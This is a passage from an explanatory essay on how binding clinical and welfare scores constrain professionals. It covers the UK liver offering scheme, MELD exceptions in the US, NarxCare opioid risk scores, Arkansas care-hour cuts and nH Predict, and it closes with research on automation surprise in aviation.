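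Whether this is an error depends on whether older patients do die that much sooner without a transplant. If they do, the formula correctly identifies the patients in most danger. But the data behind the prediction is incomplete, because patients who receive a liver leave the waiting list, usually when they are very ill, and nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it. The modellers thought that this kind of bias, along with short follow-up, might make the predictions inaccurate.

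Younger patients wait longer in practice. Super Punch (2024), a blog, quotes a BBC report that they waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh modelling supports the weaker claim that younger patients have to be much sicker.

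NHSBT told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. In support of the second claim, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Death rates on the list also became equal across age groups, which suggests that the old system had disadvantaged older patients. A fall in overall deaths is compatible with longer waits for younger patients.

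Later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) gives a range of 6% to 12% since then, depending on the year. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period. The scheme also replaced regional sharing with national sharing on the day it introduced the new score, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing accounts for some of the lives saved.

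### When cancer raised predicted survival

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to The Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added liver cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and recalculated their scores. The patients became less likely to receive an offer because the model predicted that they would live longer without a transplant. A small tumour roughly doubled their predicted survival.

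The effect also appeared in practice. In the scheme's first three years, the score rarely directed a liver to anyone with cancer. Patients with cancer were 58% more likely than those with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 22% to 106%).

The likely cause is that the developers fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer. The patients with cancer may have been otherwise healthier, for example because doctors listed them for their tumour while their liver still worked fairly well. Each model could then describe its own group accurately and still give an absurd answer for a patient moved from the other group. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the fault was invisible in the equations and appeared only when researchers ran simulated patients through both models. Publishing the equations behind Australia's home-care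 algorithm would therefore be only a first step towards finding such faults.

Transplant clinicians in Leeds and London answered the letter in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the clinicians argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They added that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Their argument is a good reason to rank some patients with cancer lower, but it doesn't justify the prediction that the same person, with the same liver, would live longer with a tumour than without one.

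### Who has changed the score

The people who run the scheme have changed it several times, as the Ninety Month Review and later documents record.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 11–19 September 2019 | An unexpected and untested change arrived with new kidney and pancreas schemes and altered how many patients appeared as candidates for a liver. NHSBT removed it after eight days. |
| 27 March–9 July 2020 | During the first wave of COVID-19, centres could use an offered liver for any clinically urgent patient, whoever ranked first. |
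| 4 October 2022 | NHSBT updated the weights and survival curves used in the score. |
| 23 May 2023 | After discussion in its committees, NHSBT set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer. |
| September 2025 | A draft review of the whole scheme recommended a redesign. |
| December 2025 | NHSBT announced that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. |

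The 2022 update was meant to correct how the formula handled cancer, but it kept the five-year cap. The 2023 change is unusual because people removed the inpatient factor even though it was statistically significant, meaning that it helped to predict survival. Unlike individual clinicians, the committee could change the formula, but only for all patients at once.

*NLOS*, a response from the charity PSC Support, sets out several of the review's further recommendations. The charity is for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in a person's twenties or thirties. The review recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, that it measure need by more than the risk of death, possibly including quality of life, and that it give standard extra points for certain diagnoses. It also recommended giving patients and doctors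 a calculator that shows the patient's score. The charity noted a finding that NHSBT had left some previously agreed adjustments unimplemented for more than five years, so the recommendations may not lead to prompt changes.

Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the implementation. Rowe appears to be the same Rowe who co-wrote the letter about cancer. At the end of 2025, NHSBT's statisticians were still helping to evaluate the changes arising from the review. Patients were still ranked by the score as revised in 2022 and 2023.

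### What a transplant doctor can still do

A surgeon can decline a liver she thinks is wrong for her patient, and surgeons often do. The Ninety Month Review counted a median of two offers to named patients per donor, and a maximum of 18. One patient received 34 offers, and 69 patients received at least 11. Those patients stayed on the list while they or their teams declined livers or other obstacles prevented the transplant.

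A surgeon can override the ranking only by declining a liver offered to her patient. She cannot move him up, even if she thinks he is in more danger than the score suggests. Ms C's surgeon has to wait until the formula ranks Ms C first or the teams of the patients ranked above her decline. If Mr D's surgeon declines the liver offered to him, it goes to the next patient in the ranking, and the surgeon has no say in who that is.

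There is a sensible reason for this asymmetry. Declining a liver means giving up something on a patient's behalf, so a surgeon has little reason to do it without good cause. If she could promote her patient, she would always have a reason to do so, and someone she had never met would be worse off. But the arrangement only lets surgeons correct the formula when it ranks a patient too high, by declining the liver so that it can go to someone else. Nobody who notices that a patient is ranked too low can act on it.

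The score governs only livers from donors who died because their brain stopped functioning. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, NHSBT offers the liver to a transplant centre, and the centre chooses the patient. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, these livers accounted for 1,699 of 6,623 transplants, or 26%. PSC Support calls them a lifeline because they have given doctors some scope to help people whom the score ranks too low. It wants centres to keep choosing the patients for these livers until a revised scheme has proved fair.

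The UK therefore uses both a binding score and local discretion, and the same doctors work under both. This could show how clinicians use discretion, but a simple comparison of outcomes would mislead, because livers from the two kinds of donor differ in quality and centres give them to different kinds of patient. The charity's account also does not establish how often centres choose well, because the charity speaks for patients who benefited from local choice, and no equivalent group speaks for the patients whom centres passed over.

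### Appeals, and exceptions for whole groups

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned by accident that the score existed and would decide whether she got a liver. The Financial Times published her story in 2023, and Narayanan and colleagues retell it. She asked for an explanation and was repeatedly told that she would not understand it. Her liver doctors knew little about the formula. She eventually found an online calculator, built by a surgeon's research team, that showed her how the score treated someone of her age. She also discovered that no doctor could override her score and that she could not appeal it.

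The UK has had a National Appeals Panel since 2011, but it only decides whether people who do not meet the standard criteria can join the list. Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* that those criteria do not cover every clinical situation. Panel members from several disciplines therefore consider each appeal on its own facts. The panel cannot help a patient who is already on the list but ranks too low. The 2025 review recommended a separate process for appeals about priority, and PSC Support wants it to start immediately.

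NHSBT gives some patients extra priority by rule. Patients with certain diagnoses receive additional waiting time, including those with hepatopulmonary syndrome, in which liver disease impairs the lungs (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2024). A pilot also gave priority to patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure, a sudden collapse in someone with long-standing liver disease. These patients had usually died before a liver arrived. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, reports that 52 of them joined the list during the pilot. Of the 42 who received a transplant, 77% were alive a year later. All ten who did not receive one died within 13 days. The two groups may have differed in how ill they were to begin with, but the gap is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

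Exceptions for groups have an advantage over individual ones because a committee can weigh the evidence once, in public, and no patient needs a persuasive doctor. But they are slow, and they help only people who share a recognised problem with enough others. Changing the rules can also take a lot of pressure, as it did in UK heart allocation. The rules placed children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or older, and children waited five times longer. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that NHSBT announced higher priority for children on 2 December 2026, after doctors and families had campaigned for it. Until then, a paediatric cardiologist who was certain that the ranking was wrong for a particular child could only campaign to change the rules.

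### How the United States allows exceptions

American liver allocation starts from a simpler score and lets doctors ask for a departure from it. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) estimates a patient's risk of dying within three months without a transplant, and makes no attempt to predict how long the patient would live with one. The original version, which the United States adopted for allocation in 2002, used three blood tests:

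MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin rises when the liver fails to clear waste, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Here ln is the natural logarithm. A hypothetical patient, Mr E, with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1, scores 15 on a scale from 6 to 40. The current version, MELD 3.0, adds sodium, albumin and the patient's sex, but works in the same way.

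MELD serves most patients well but badly underestimates the danger for some. If Mr E has a small liver cancer, his liver may keep working while the tumour grows until a transplant can no longer cure him. None of the three blood tests measures the tumour's growth. His transplant programme can obtain an exception, which replaces his calculated score with a higher one. Patients with common problems such as liver cancer can qualify for a standard exception if they meet published criteria. For anyone else, the programme must make a case to reviewers.

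Until 2019 those reviewers sat on eleven regional boards, which differed in which requests they approved and how many points they gave, so a patient's chance of an exception depended partly on where the patient lived. Reviewers also judged requests from programmes in their own region, and their own patients might be competing for the same livers. Exceptions tended to lead to more exceptions, because once many patients in an area had extra points, it took a higher score to get a liver there, and patients without an exception fell further behind. The standard points for liver cancer added to the problem because they rose every three months, even if the tumour was stable.

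The National Liver Review Board replaced the eleven boards in May 2019. Its reviewers come from a nationwide pool of liver physicians and surgeons, according to *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS*, a proposal from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant rules. The reviewers follow common guidance, and a programme can appeal if they refuse a request, as OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* explains.

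The 2019 reform also set most standard exception scores at three points below the median score of transplant recipients in the surrounding area. If that median is 28, Mr E gets 25, and he no longer gains points merely by waiting. The link to the median keeps exception scores from outpacing other patients' scores, and the three-point deduction gives some preference to patients whose blood tests show that they are in danger. An exception is still worth a different number of points in different places, but the difference now follows from a published rule.

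Unlike a British doctor, an American doctor who thinks the score is wrong can put the facts of one case to people with the power to change the result, though she cannot grant the request herself. This takes time and paperwork, and the patient still depends on a programme that is willing to write a good application. Standard exceptions reduce that dependence for common diagnoses. The British review's standard points and appeals process for priority would bring the two systems closer together.

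### When doctors can change only the inputs

A doctor who cannot override a patient's rank can sometimes change the data used to calculate it, and often she should. The UK score depends on blood tests and other facts that change as a patient gets better or worse. Transplant centres have to send accurate and regular updates so that the ranking reflects each patient's present condition, and the formula can't work without these corrections. If Ms C's bilirubin doubles and her centre reports it, her score should change.

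Even true data can mislead if the timing is selective. If a centre repeats blood tests as soon as a patient seems worse, but waits until the next deadline when he seems better, its patients will rank a little too high without any false report. Fixed update schedules limit this by taking most of the choice of timing away from the people who benefit from it.

Doctors have more scope to affect a patient's rank through treatment than through timing. In October 2018 the United States changed its heart allocation system from three levels of urgency for patients on the active list to six. The new rules gave the second-highest level to many patients who had an intra-aortic balloon pump, a device that doctors thread through an artery to help a failing heart. Patients who were stable on a long-term implanted pump usually went to the fourth level. Fewer than one in ten heart recipients had a balloon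 pump at the time of transplant before the change, and roughly a quarter did afterwards.

Some rise was to be expected even if doctors treated everyone as before, because patients with balloon pumps now had priority and more of them would receive hearts. But doctors also put more patients on balloon pumps when they joined the list, and priority for existing pump patients cannot explain that. Some teams were apparently choosing the treatment at least partly for the rank it brought.

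This is strategic treatment, and it is hard to police because the hospital accurately reports that the patient has the pump, and a doctor can usually give a medical reason for using it. The doctor may also be right that the patient is as ill as the higher rank implies and that the rules leave no other way to show it. But the pump can cause bleeding, infection and damage to blood vessels, and the patient takes on these risks to hold a place in the queue. If every hospital does the same, more patients run the risks and nobody gains an advantage. Any formula that counts a doctor's decision as evidence of how ill someone is creates this incentive. Until May 2023, the UK liver score counted whether a patient was in hospital, which depends partly on the hospital's decision to admit them.

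The German cases were different because the data was false. In 2012 investigators found that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had manipulated data on patients waiting for livers, and a wider audit found serious irregularities at three other centres, in Leipzig, Munich and Münster. Among other things, staff had reported patients as receiving dialysis when they were not. This could raise a patient's MELD score because the rules assign a creatinine of 4 to anyone on regular dialysis. A false entry would add 9.57 × ln(4), or 13 points, to Mr E's score, taking it from 15 to 28 without any change in his health.

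Germany had 1,200 deceased organ donors in 2011 and 876 in 2013. Donation was already falling before the scandal, so the scandal cannot explain the whole decline, but many people in Germany blamed a loss of trust. A court in Göttingen acquitted the surgeon at the centre of the first case in 2015, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. Proving that a false entry caused a particular person's death is very difficult when the liver might have gone to any of several people. In 2013 the German parliament made it a crime to falsify patient data for the waiting list, so prosecutors no longer need to identify a victim.

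In most cases, a reviewer can tell correction, strategic treatment and fraud apart by asking whether the entry is true and whether the doctor would have given the treatment if it did not affect the patient's rank. Records and spot checks can usually answer the first question. The second is about motive, and the best evidence is often a pattern across many patients, such as a jump in the use of one device in the months after a rule change. The same questions apply when Australian assessors reopen a completed home-care assessment to change an answer, although assessors cannot change the result by choosing a different treatment.

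## Opioid risk, care hours and length of stay, where secrecy or management fixes the result

In Australian home care and British liver transplantation, published rules prevent users from replacing the result. Three American scores have had similar power for less obvious reasons. NarxCare rates a patient's history with opioids and other controlled drugs. An Arkansas algorithm set the hours of home care that disabled people received. nH Predict estimates how long an older patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital.

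### What NarxCare computes

US states record the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, such as opioids, sedatives and stimulants, in databases called prescription drug monitoring programmes. NarxCare, made by the Kentucky company Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), turns the entries about a patient into scores from 000 to 999. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use NarxCare, according to the company's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*.

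Three of the scores, the Narx Scores, measure a patient's exposure to narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) describes the calculation:

1. Count the patient's prescribers and pharmacies, the total dose, and the days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlapped. Do this for the last two months, six months, year and two years.
2. Convert each count to a rank from 0 to 99 against other patients in the state.
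3. Average each measure's ranks over the four periods.
4. Take a weighted average of the results, which gives the first two digits.
5. Add the number of active prescriptions as the third digit.

In the manual's example, a patient has average ranks of 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. The weights are 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2:

(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) ÷ 8 = 63

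A patient with two active narcotic prescriptions has a score of 632. Half of the score's weighting is based on doses, and half on the pattern of prescribers, pharmacies and overlapping prescriptions. A patient prescribed a high dose by one doctor can therefore get the same middling score as a patient prescribed low doses by many.

The fourth number, the Overdose Risk Score, measures how closely a patient resembles people who died of an accidental overdose. It comes from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, which here weights ten facts about the patient and converts the total into a probability.

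| Input | Share of the weight |
|---|---|
| Past use of medication for opioid addiction | 30.4% |
| High-risk prescriptions in the past year | 18.9% |
| Male sex | 15.8% |
| Pharmacies that supplied opioids or sedatives | 10.1% |
| Age | up to 6.3% |
| Overlapping opioid or sedative prescriptions | 6.1% |
| More than six opioid prescriptions in the past year | 4.9% |
| Three other inputs | under 1% each |

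Treatment for addiction carries the most weight, so a patient who seeks help raises their score. Age and sex alone can also produce a fairly high score. A 56-year-old man whose only controlled drug was a single prescription for testosterone scores 320.

WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) reported that only the company knew how it derived this score. Bamboo Health has since released the inputs and their relative weights, so the formula is no longer entirely secret. But outsiders still can't recompute a patient's score from the manual, because it omits the model's coefficients.

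Sources also disagree about what data the score uses. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, wrote in *Dosing Discrimination* that the company concedes it gathers court records and criminal and sexual trauma histories. The company did once claim in promotional material that the model "may include" medical claims, health records and criminal justice data. It told WIRED that it had designed the score to accept such data but that no state had chosen to add any. In Bamboo Health's 2023 slides, *NarxCare & the Overdose Risk Score*, the prescription database is again the only source.

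The company's account is better supported, at least for the current score. It fits the ten published inputs, whereas the rival account relies largely on old marketing about what the software could do. Some states put drug convictions in their prescription databases, but the published list of inputs, which outsiders have to take on trust, does not include convictions.

### Who sees the scores, and who can correct them

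Doctors and pharmacists see the scores in the state's report or in their own record system. They can also see the underlying prescriptions and, in the current version, some of the factors behind the Overdose Risk Score. Patients cannot open NarxCare, but they can ask the state for a copy of their prescription data.

Neither the patient nor the prescriber can edit a score, but either can ask the state's database administrator to correct an error in the prescription record. That doesn't help when the record is accurate but misleading, as it was for a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan whom WIRED calls Kathryn.

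Kathryn went to hospital in July 2020 with severe pain from endometriosis. On her fourth day, a member of staff told her about high scores in her chart and said she would get no more opioids. Two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. Kathryn eventually worked out that the likely cause was medication for her two rescue dogs. They took opioids, sedatives and barbiturates, and prescriptions for animals go under the owner's name. The company behind NarxCare told WIRED that pets very rarely raise a score.

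Other causes are more common. When a clinic has rotating staff, one course of treatment can look like a search for willing prescribers. The manual gives the example of a patient with 17 prescribers in a year. WIRED cites a study in which 20% of the patients most likely to be flagged as "doctor shoppers" had cancer, which often requires several specialists.

Low scores can mislead too. The software displays "OOO" (three letter Os) when data is missing and "000" (three zeros) when a patient has no recorded exposure. A hurried doctor could easily mistake missing data for a clean history.

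### Why a doctor who is free to prescribe may refuse

Elizabeth Amirault, who has several painful conditions, was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement when a nurse practitioner in Indiana refused her opioids. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, she recalled him saying, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can’t give you any narcotics." No rule in NarxCare required him to refuse, and its maker, Bamboo Health, tells users never to treat the scores as the sole justification for giving or withholding a drug.

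Doctors are under pressure to follow the score, even if they think it is wrong, because doing so lowers their own risk. Most states require prescribers to check the database before they prescribe controlled drugs, and a doctor who doesn't can lose her licence. The Drug Enforcement Administration, the federal agency that polices controlled drugs, uses the same data to look for doctors who prescribe too much. If a doctor prescribes despite a high score and the patient overdoses, investigators can argue that she ignored a warning, but if she refuses, the database does not record the patient's pain.

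Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, believes that data systems of this kind played a part in his prosecution. Officers raided his office in 2016, he lost his licence a year later, and prosecutors indicted him in 2018. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruan v. United States* that prosecutors must prove a doctor knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorised, which protects doctors who prescribe in good faith from conviction. A jury acquitted Pompy of all charges in 2023, but he was then still trying to get his licence back.

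Refusing to prescribe opioids can endanger patients. WIRED reports that, among people on long-term opioids, stopping the prescription without effective alternative care is associated with nearly three times the risk of overdose death. Part of that association may arise because doctors are more likely to stop prescribing to people already in danger.

The stories of Kathryn and Amirault cannot show how often a score changes a decision, or how often that change is harmful. Some clinicians would have refused even without a score, after reading the prescription list. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found that nobody had evaluated the Overdose Risk Score's effect on patients or prescribers.

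### How well the Overdose Risk Score works

Bamboo Health developed the score by comparing more than 5,000 people who died of overdoses in one Midwestern state with about 500,000 other patients who took controlled drugs. It reports a sensitivity of 71%, a specificity of 79% and a precision of 77%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, so 77% seems to mean that about three in four flagged patients died of an overdose.

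The company's own table rules that reading out. Even in the highest band, from 800 to 999, 42 people had died and 85 had not, a precision of 33%. The reported figure makes sense only for a sample in which half the people died. If p is the share of people who have the outcome, then:

precision = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

With p at one half, this gives the reported 77%. But overdose deaths are rare. If 100 of 100,000 patients will die of an overdose, the score would flag 71 of them and 20,979 patients who will not, so about one flagged patient in 300 would die of an overdose.

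The score also did much worse when Bamboo Health tested it in a second state, on about 400 patients who had died and 32,000 others. In the first state, people who scored 500 to 599 had 182 times the odds of death of people who scored under 200. In the second, people who scored 500 or more had 4.8 times the odds of the under-200 group, and people who scored 200 to 299 had 3.8 times the odds, so the score barely distinguished high-scoring patients from those in the 200s. The company cautions that few people in the second sample had high scores.

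The company reports a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 73% for this second test. No cut-off in its table produces both. A cut-off at 300 catches 75% of the people who died, but it also flags 64% of those who did not, which is a specificity of 36%. The company rounded the counts, but rounding cannot explain a gap that large.

In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, independent researchers Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the model by training similar ones on California's prescription database and a national set of insurance claims. Their models' precision ranged from 1% to 32%, against a company benchmark of 75%. The researchers suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that its method may have leaked information about the outcome into the model. They also acknowledge that their models predicted different outcomes from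 the company's, namely the start of addiction treatment and diagnoses of opioid-related harm.

The rarity of those outcomes may explain most of the gap. About 1% of the Californian patients and 11% of the people in the insurance data had the outcome. By the formula above, a model with the sensitivity and specificity that Bamboo Health claims would have a precision of 3% in the first group and 30% in the second. The study is therefore weak evidence that the company's model is worse than advertised, but it does give doctors a good reason to ignore the precision figure.

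Evidence on the Narx Scores is also thin. One study found only fair agreement between the narcotics score and a standard questionnaire about substance use, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*.

Better testing is possible. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, has its own opioid risk model, STORM. Its developers tested it on 1,135,601 patients, almost everyone the service had prescribed opioids in 2010. Researchers then ran randomised evaluations of what happened when staff used it. McElfresh and colleagues, several of whom work for the veterans' department, note that STORM predicts less well for older, female and non-white veterans. Nobody had published a comparable breakdown for NarxCare.

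### Bamboo Health's answer and the petitions to the FDA

Bamboo Health says the Overdose Risk Score "does not predict" whether anyone will overdose, and only highlights similarities with people who did. Earlier material made stronger claims. *Overdose Risk Score*, a tutorial on the Texas database's website, says the score represents "the risk of unintentional overdose death". *Explain the Overdose Risk Score*, a guide for Nevada users, advised them to consider hospital admission or a referral if a patient showed evidence of a substance use disorder, but also warned against using NarxCare as the sole justification for a decision.

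These descriptions matter because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software, but not all, as a device. Bamboo Health told Axios (*FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device*, 2023) that NarxCare is "expressly exempt" because it makes no clinical recommendations. Wang and colleagues argue that software that produces a risk score for a disease or condition is not exempt, and that users cannot independently review how NarxCare calculates its scores.

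The FDA has not settled the question. In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit, asked the agency to declare NarxCare a misbranded device and take it off the market. The FDA rejected the petition that July on procedural grounds, as Anson reported in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. In spring 2025 the Doctor Patient Forum, which represents people with chronic pain, filed another petition, asking for a formal review and for companies to disclose their algorithms. That petition had drawn more than 1,000 comments by May, according to *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025).

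In February 2026 Wang and colleagues still described NarxCare as outside device regulation. That July the FDA asked for public comments on the safety of software it does not treat as a device (Hall Render, *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety*, 2026). The request was for a general report on such software, which would not decide the petition.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

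Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help some disabled and older people in Arkansas stay out of nursing homes. Until 2016 a state nurse visited each person, went through a questionnaire and used her judgement to set their weekly hours of care. From January 2016 the Department of Human Services used an algorithm to set the hours. The nurse still asked more than 280 questions, and the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to sort people into groups that determined their hours.

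The nurse could record a different answer if the facts supported it, but she could no longer add hours when the total looked too low. People on the programme received notices of their new hours with little explanation. In 2016 a federal judge found the notices inadequate.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and use the toilet, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The Verge reported her case in 2018, and also described an amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems because the person had no foot. A one-point difference in the answers to a few questions could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. Mrs A, in the invented example, lost her hours in the same way.

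Lawsuits also exposed errors in the software. The vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which changed the results for hundreds of people, in most cases lowering their hours. The vendor's president accepted that the cerebral palsy error was his company's fault. On the diabetes error, he said that as far as the company knew, it had been using the right version.

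A nurse who met Dobbs could see that 32 hours were too few, but she could not have known that the code was wrong. Under the old system, she could have given Dobbs more hours without knowing what had caused the bad result. Her discretion would not have fixed the code for everyone else. Someone had to compare the software with the published algorithm to do that, and nobody did until lawyers challenged the cuts.

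Like Australia's health department, the Arkansas department defended its algorithm as fairer than individual discretion. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan researcher who led the algorithm's development, said its purpose was to distribute limited resources equitably. Neither argument justifies the coding errors, which left people with diabetes or cerebral palsy worse off than the designers intended.

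Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, and several others sued the department in state court. They argued that it had adopted the algorithm without giving the public the notice Arkansas law requires. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour in November 2017. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled the change invalid and barred the department from using the algorithm. Within days, the department tried to bring it back through an emergency rule, which Griffen also blocked. The state moved to a different assessment in 2019.

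Ledgerwood won on procedural grounds. The courts did not bar an algorithm from setting care hours or require that a nurse be able to overrule it. If the department had announced the algorithm properly and invited comments, it might have made the same cuts lawfully.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing-home stay

After a stroke or a broken hip, an older American often moves from hospital to a nursing facility for therapy. If the patient is in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme for people over 65, the insurer decides how long to pay for this care. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, has used a tool called nH Predict from naviHealth, a company it bought in 2020. The tool compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with the records of millions of earlier patients to estimate how many days of care the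 patient will need.

The insurer's staff see the estimate, but according to the lawsuit over the tool, patients and the facilities that treat them often do not. Officially, naviHealth's case managers could support a longer stay, and a doctor employed by the insurer had to approve any refusal to pay.

STAT, a health news outlet, reported in November 2023 that managers had told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. Its reporting drew on internal documents and former employees, who said staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to a case manager's average across patients, she could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

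The families of two dead patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, brought a proposed class action in Minnesota the same month. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care while he still needed it, and that his family spent about $150,000 on his care before he died the following year. It also alleges that the company knew the tool was wrong and relied on it because few patients appeal.

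The complaint puts the tool's error rate at 90% because patients allegedly won more than nine in ten of their appeals. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so appeal outcomes are not a reliable measure of the error rate, here or in the Australian reviews. Across Medicare Advantage in 2022, patients challenged about one in ten refusals of advance approval, and insurers reversed more than four in five of the refusals challenged. Those refusals differ somewhat from decisions to end a stay, but they suggest that a 90% reversal rate could occur without a faulty algorithm.

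The reversal rate shows that many patients who appealed should have kept their coverage. Winning an appeal may not help for long, because the insurer can soon issue another notice ending coverage. Families then have to appeal again or pay while they wait.

UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. It says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and serves as a guide to the care a patient may need in the facility and at home. It says its doctors decide coverage using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Even if this is accurate, the reported target could still matter, because a doctor may make the final decision on a file that a case manager prepared with the predicted date in mind.

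A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth refused 22.7% of requests for post-hospital care in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. The rate rose as naviHealth took on more of the work of handling these requests, but the figures cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from that of new managers or stricter policies.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims in the Lokken case, mainly because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. Their plan documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the families can argue that UnitedHealth broke this promise if an algorithm made them instead. Because a judge at that stage assumes the alleged facts are true, the ruling did not establish that the algorithm decided anyone's coverage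 or that managers enforced the target.

### How a score can bind without a rule

Bamboo Health and UnitedHealth both describe their scores as advisory and can point to a professional who makes the final decision. In Arkansas the result was binding, but the court found that the department had never validly adopted the rule that made it so. As with the sepsis alert at Beebe's hospital, the written policy doesn't settle whether a score binds, and it is more useful to know what happens to a user who goes against the score.

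| Score | What the user may do on paper | What makes departing difficult |
|---|---|---|
| NarxCare | Prescribe whatever the score | Fear of losing a licence or facing prosecution, and no way to check the number fully |
| Arkansas care hours | Correct the answers only | The department accepted the algorithm's hours |
| nH Predict | Support a longer stay | A staff target, according to former employees |

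Secrecy also makes the care-hours and length-of-stay scores harder to dispute. Dobbs's nurse had no access to the code, and a family appealing the end of a nursing-home stay may not know that a predicted date exists.

A regulator could count how often users depart from a score, but rare departures would not prove that the score constrains them, because users should agree with a score that is usually right. The clearest evidence would come from a change in the pressure to follow the score. If stays moved closer to the predicted length when managers tightened the target from 3% to 1%, while the patients and the tool stayed the same, the target was changing decisions. UnitedHealth probably has the records needed to check this. For NarxCare, researchers could compare what similar patients were prescribed before and after a state turned on the scores, provided the state did not change its prescribing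 laws at the same time.

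## Automation surprise and mode confusion

Law, secrecy and pressure from managers can all stop a user from acting on a doubt about a score, but to doubt it at all, the user needs some idea of what the system has done and what it should have done. The most detailed research on how people lose track of both comes from aircraft cockpits, where computers took over much of the flying during the 1980s.

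An automation surprise is an event in which an automated system does something its user did not expect and cannot readily explain. Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews, noticed that pilots of new automated aircraft kept asking what the aircraft was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings (1997) reviewed the problem in a handbook chapter called *Automation Surprises*. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, which covers their work on the Airbus A320, Woods and Sarter (1997) explain that doing nothing can be just as surprising if the user expected the system to act.

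### How a surprise develops

According to Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, surprises result when designers give a system more autonomy and authority without making it more observable. The risk is greatest when users also have gaps in their understanding of how the system works. A system is autonomous if it starts or changes an action without a new command, and it has authority if it can carry out the action without anyone's approval. It is observable if users can easily tell from its displays what it is doing and what it will do next.

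Users can miss information even when it is on the display. Airliners show the autopilot's current mode as a few letters on a screen in front of each pilot, and the letters change whenever the mode does. One pilot told researchers, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

A survey by Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, includes a Boeing 737 incident that shows the usual sequence. Air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did so without changing the cruise altitude in the flight computer. The aircraft then stayed level when it should have started to descend, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out why. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which triggered an alert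 at air traffic control.

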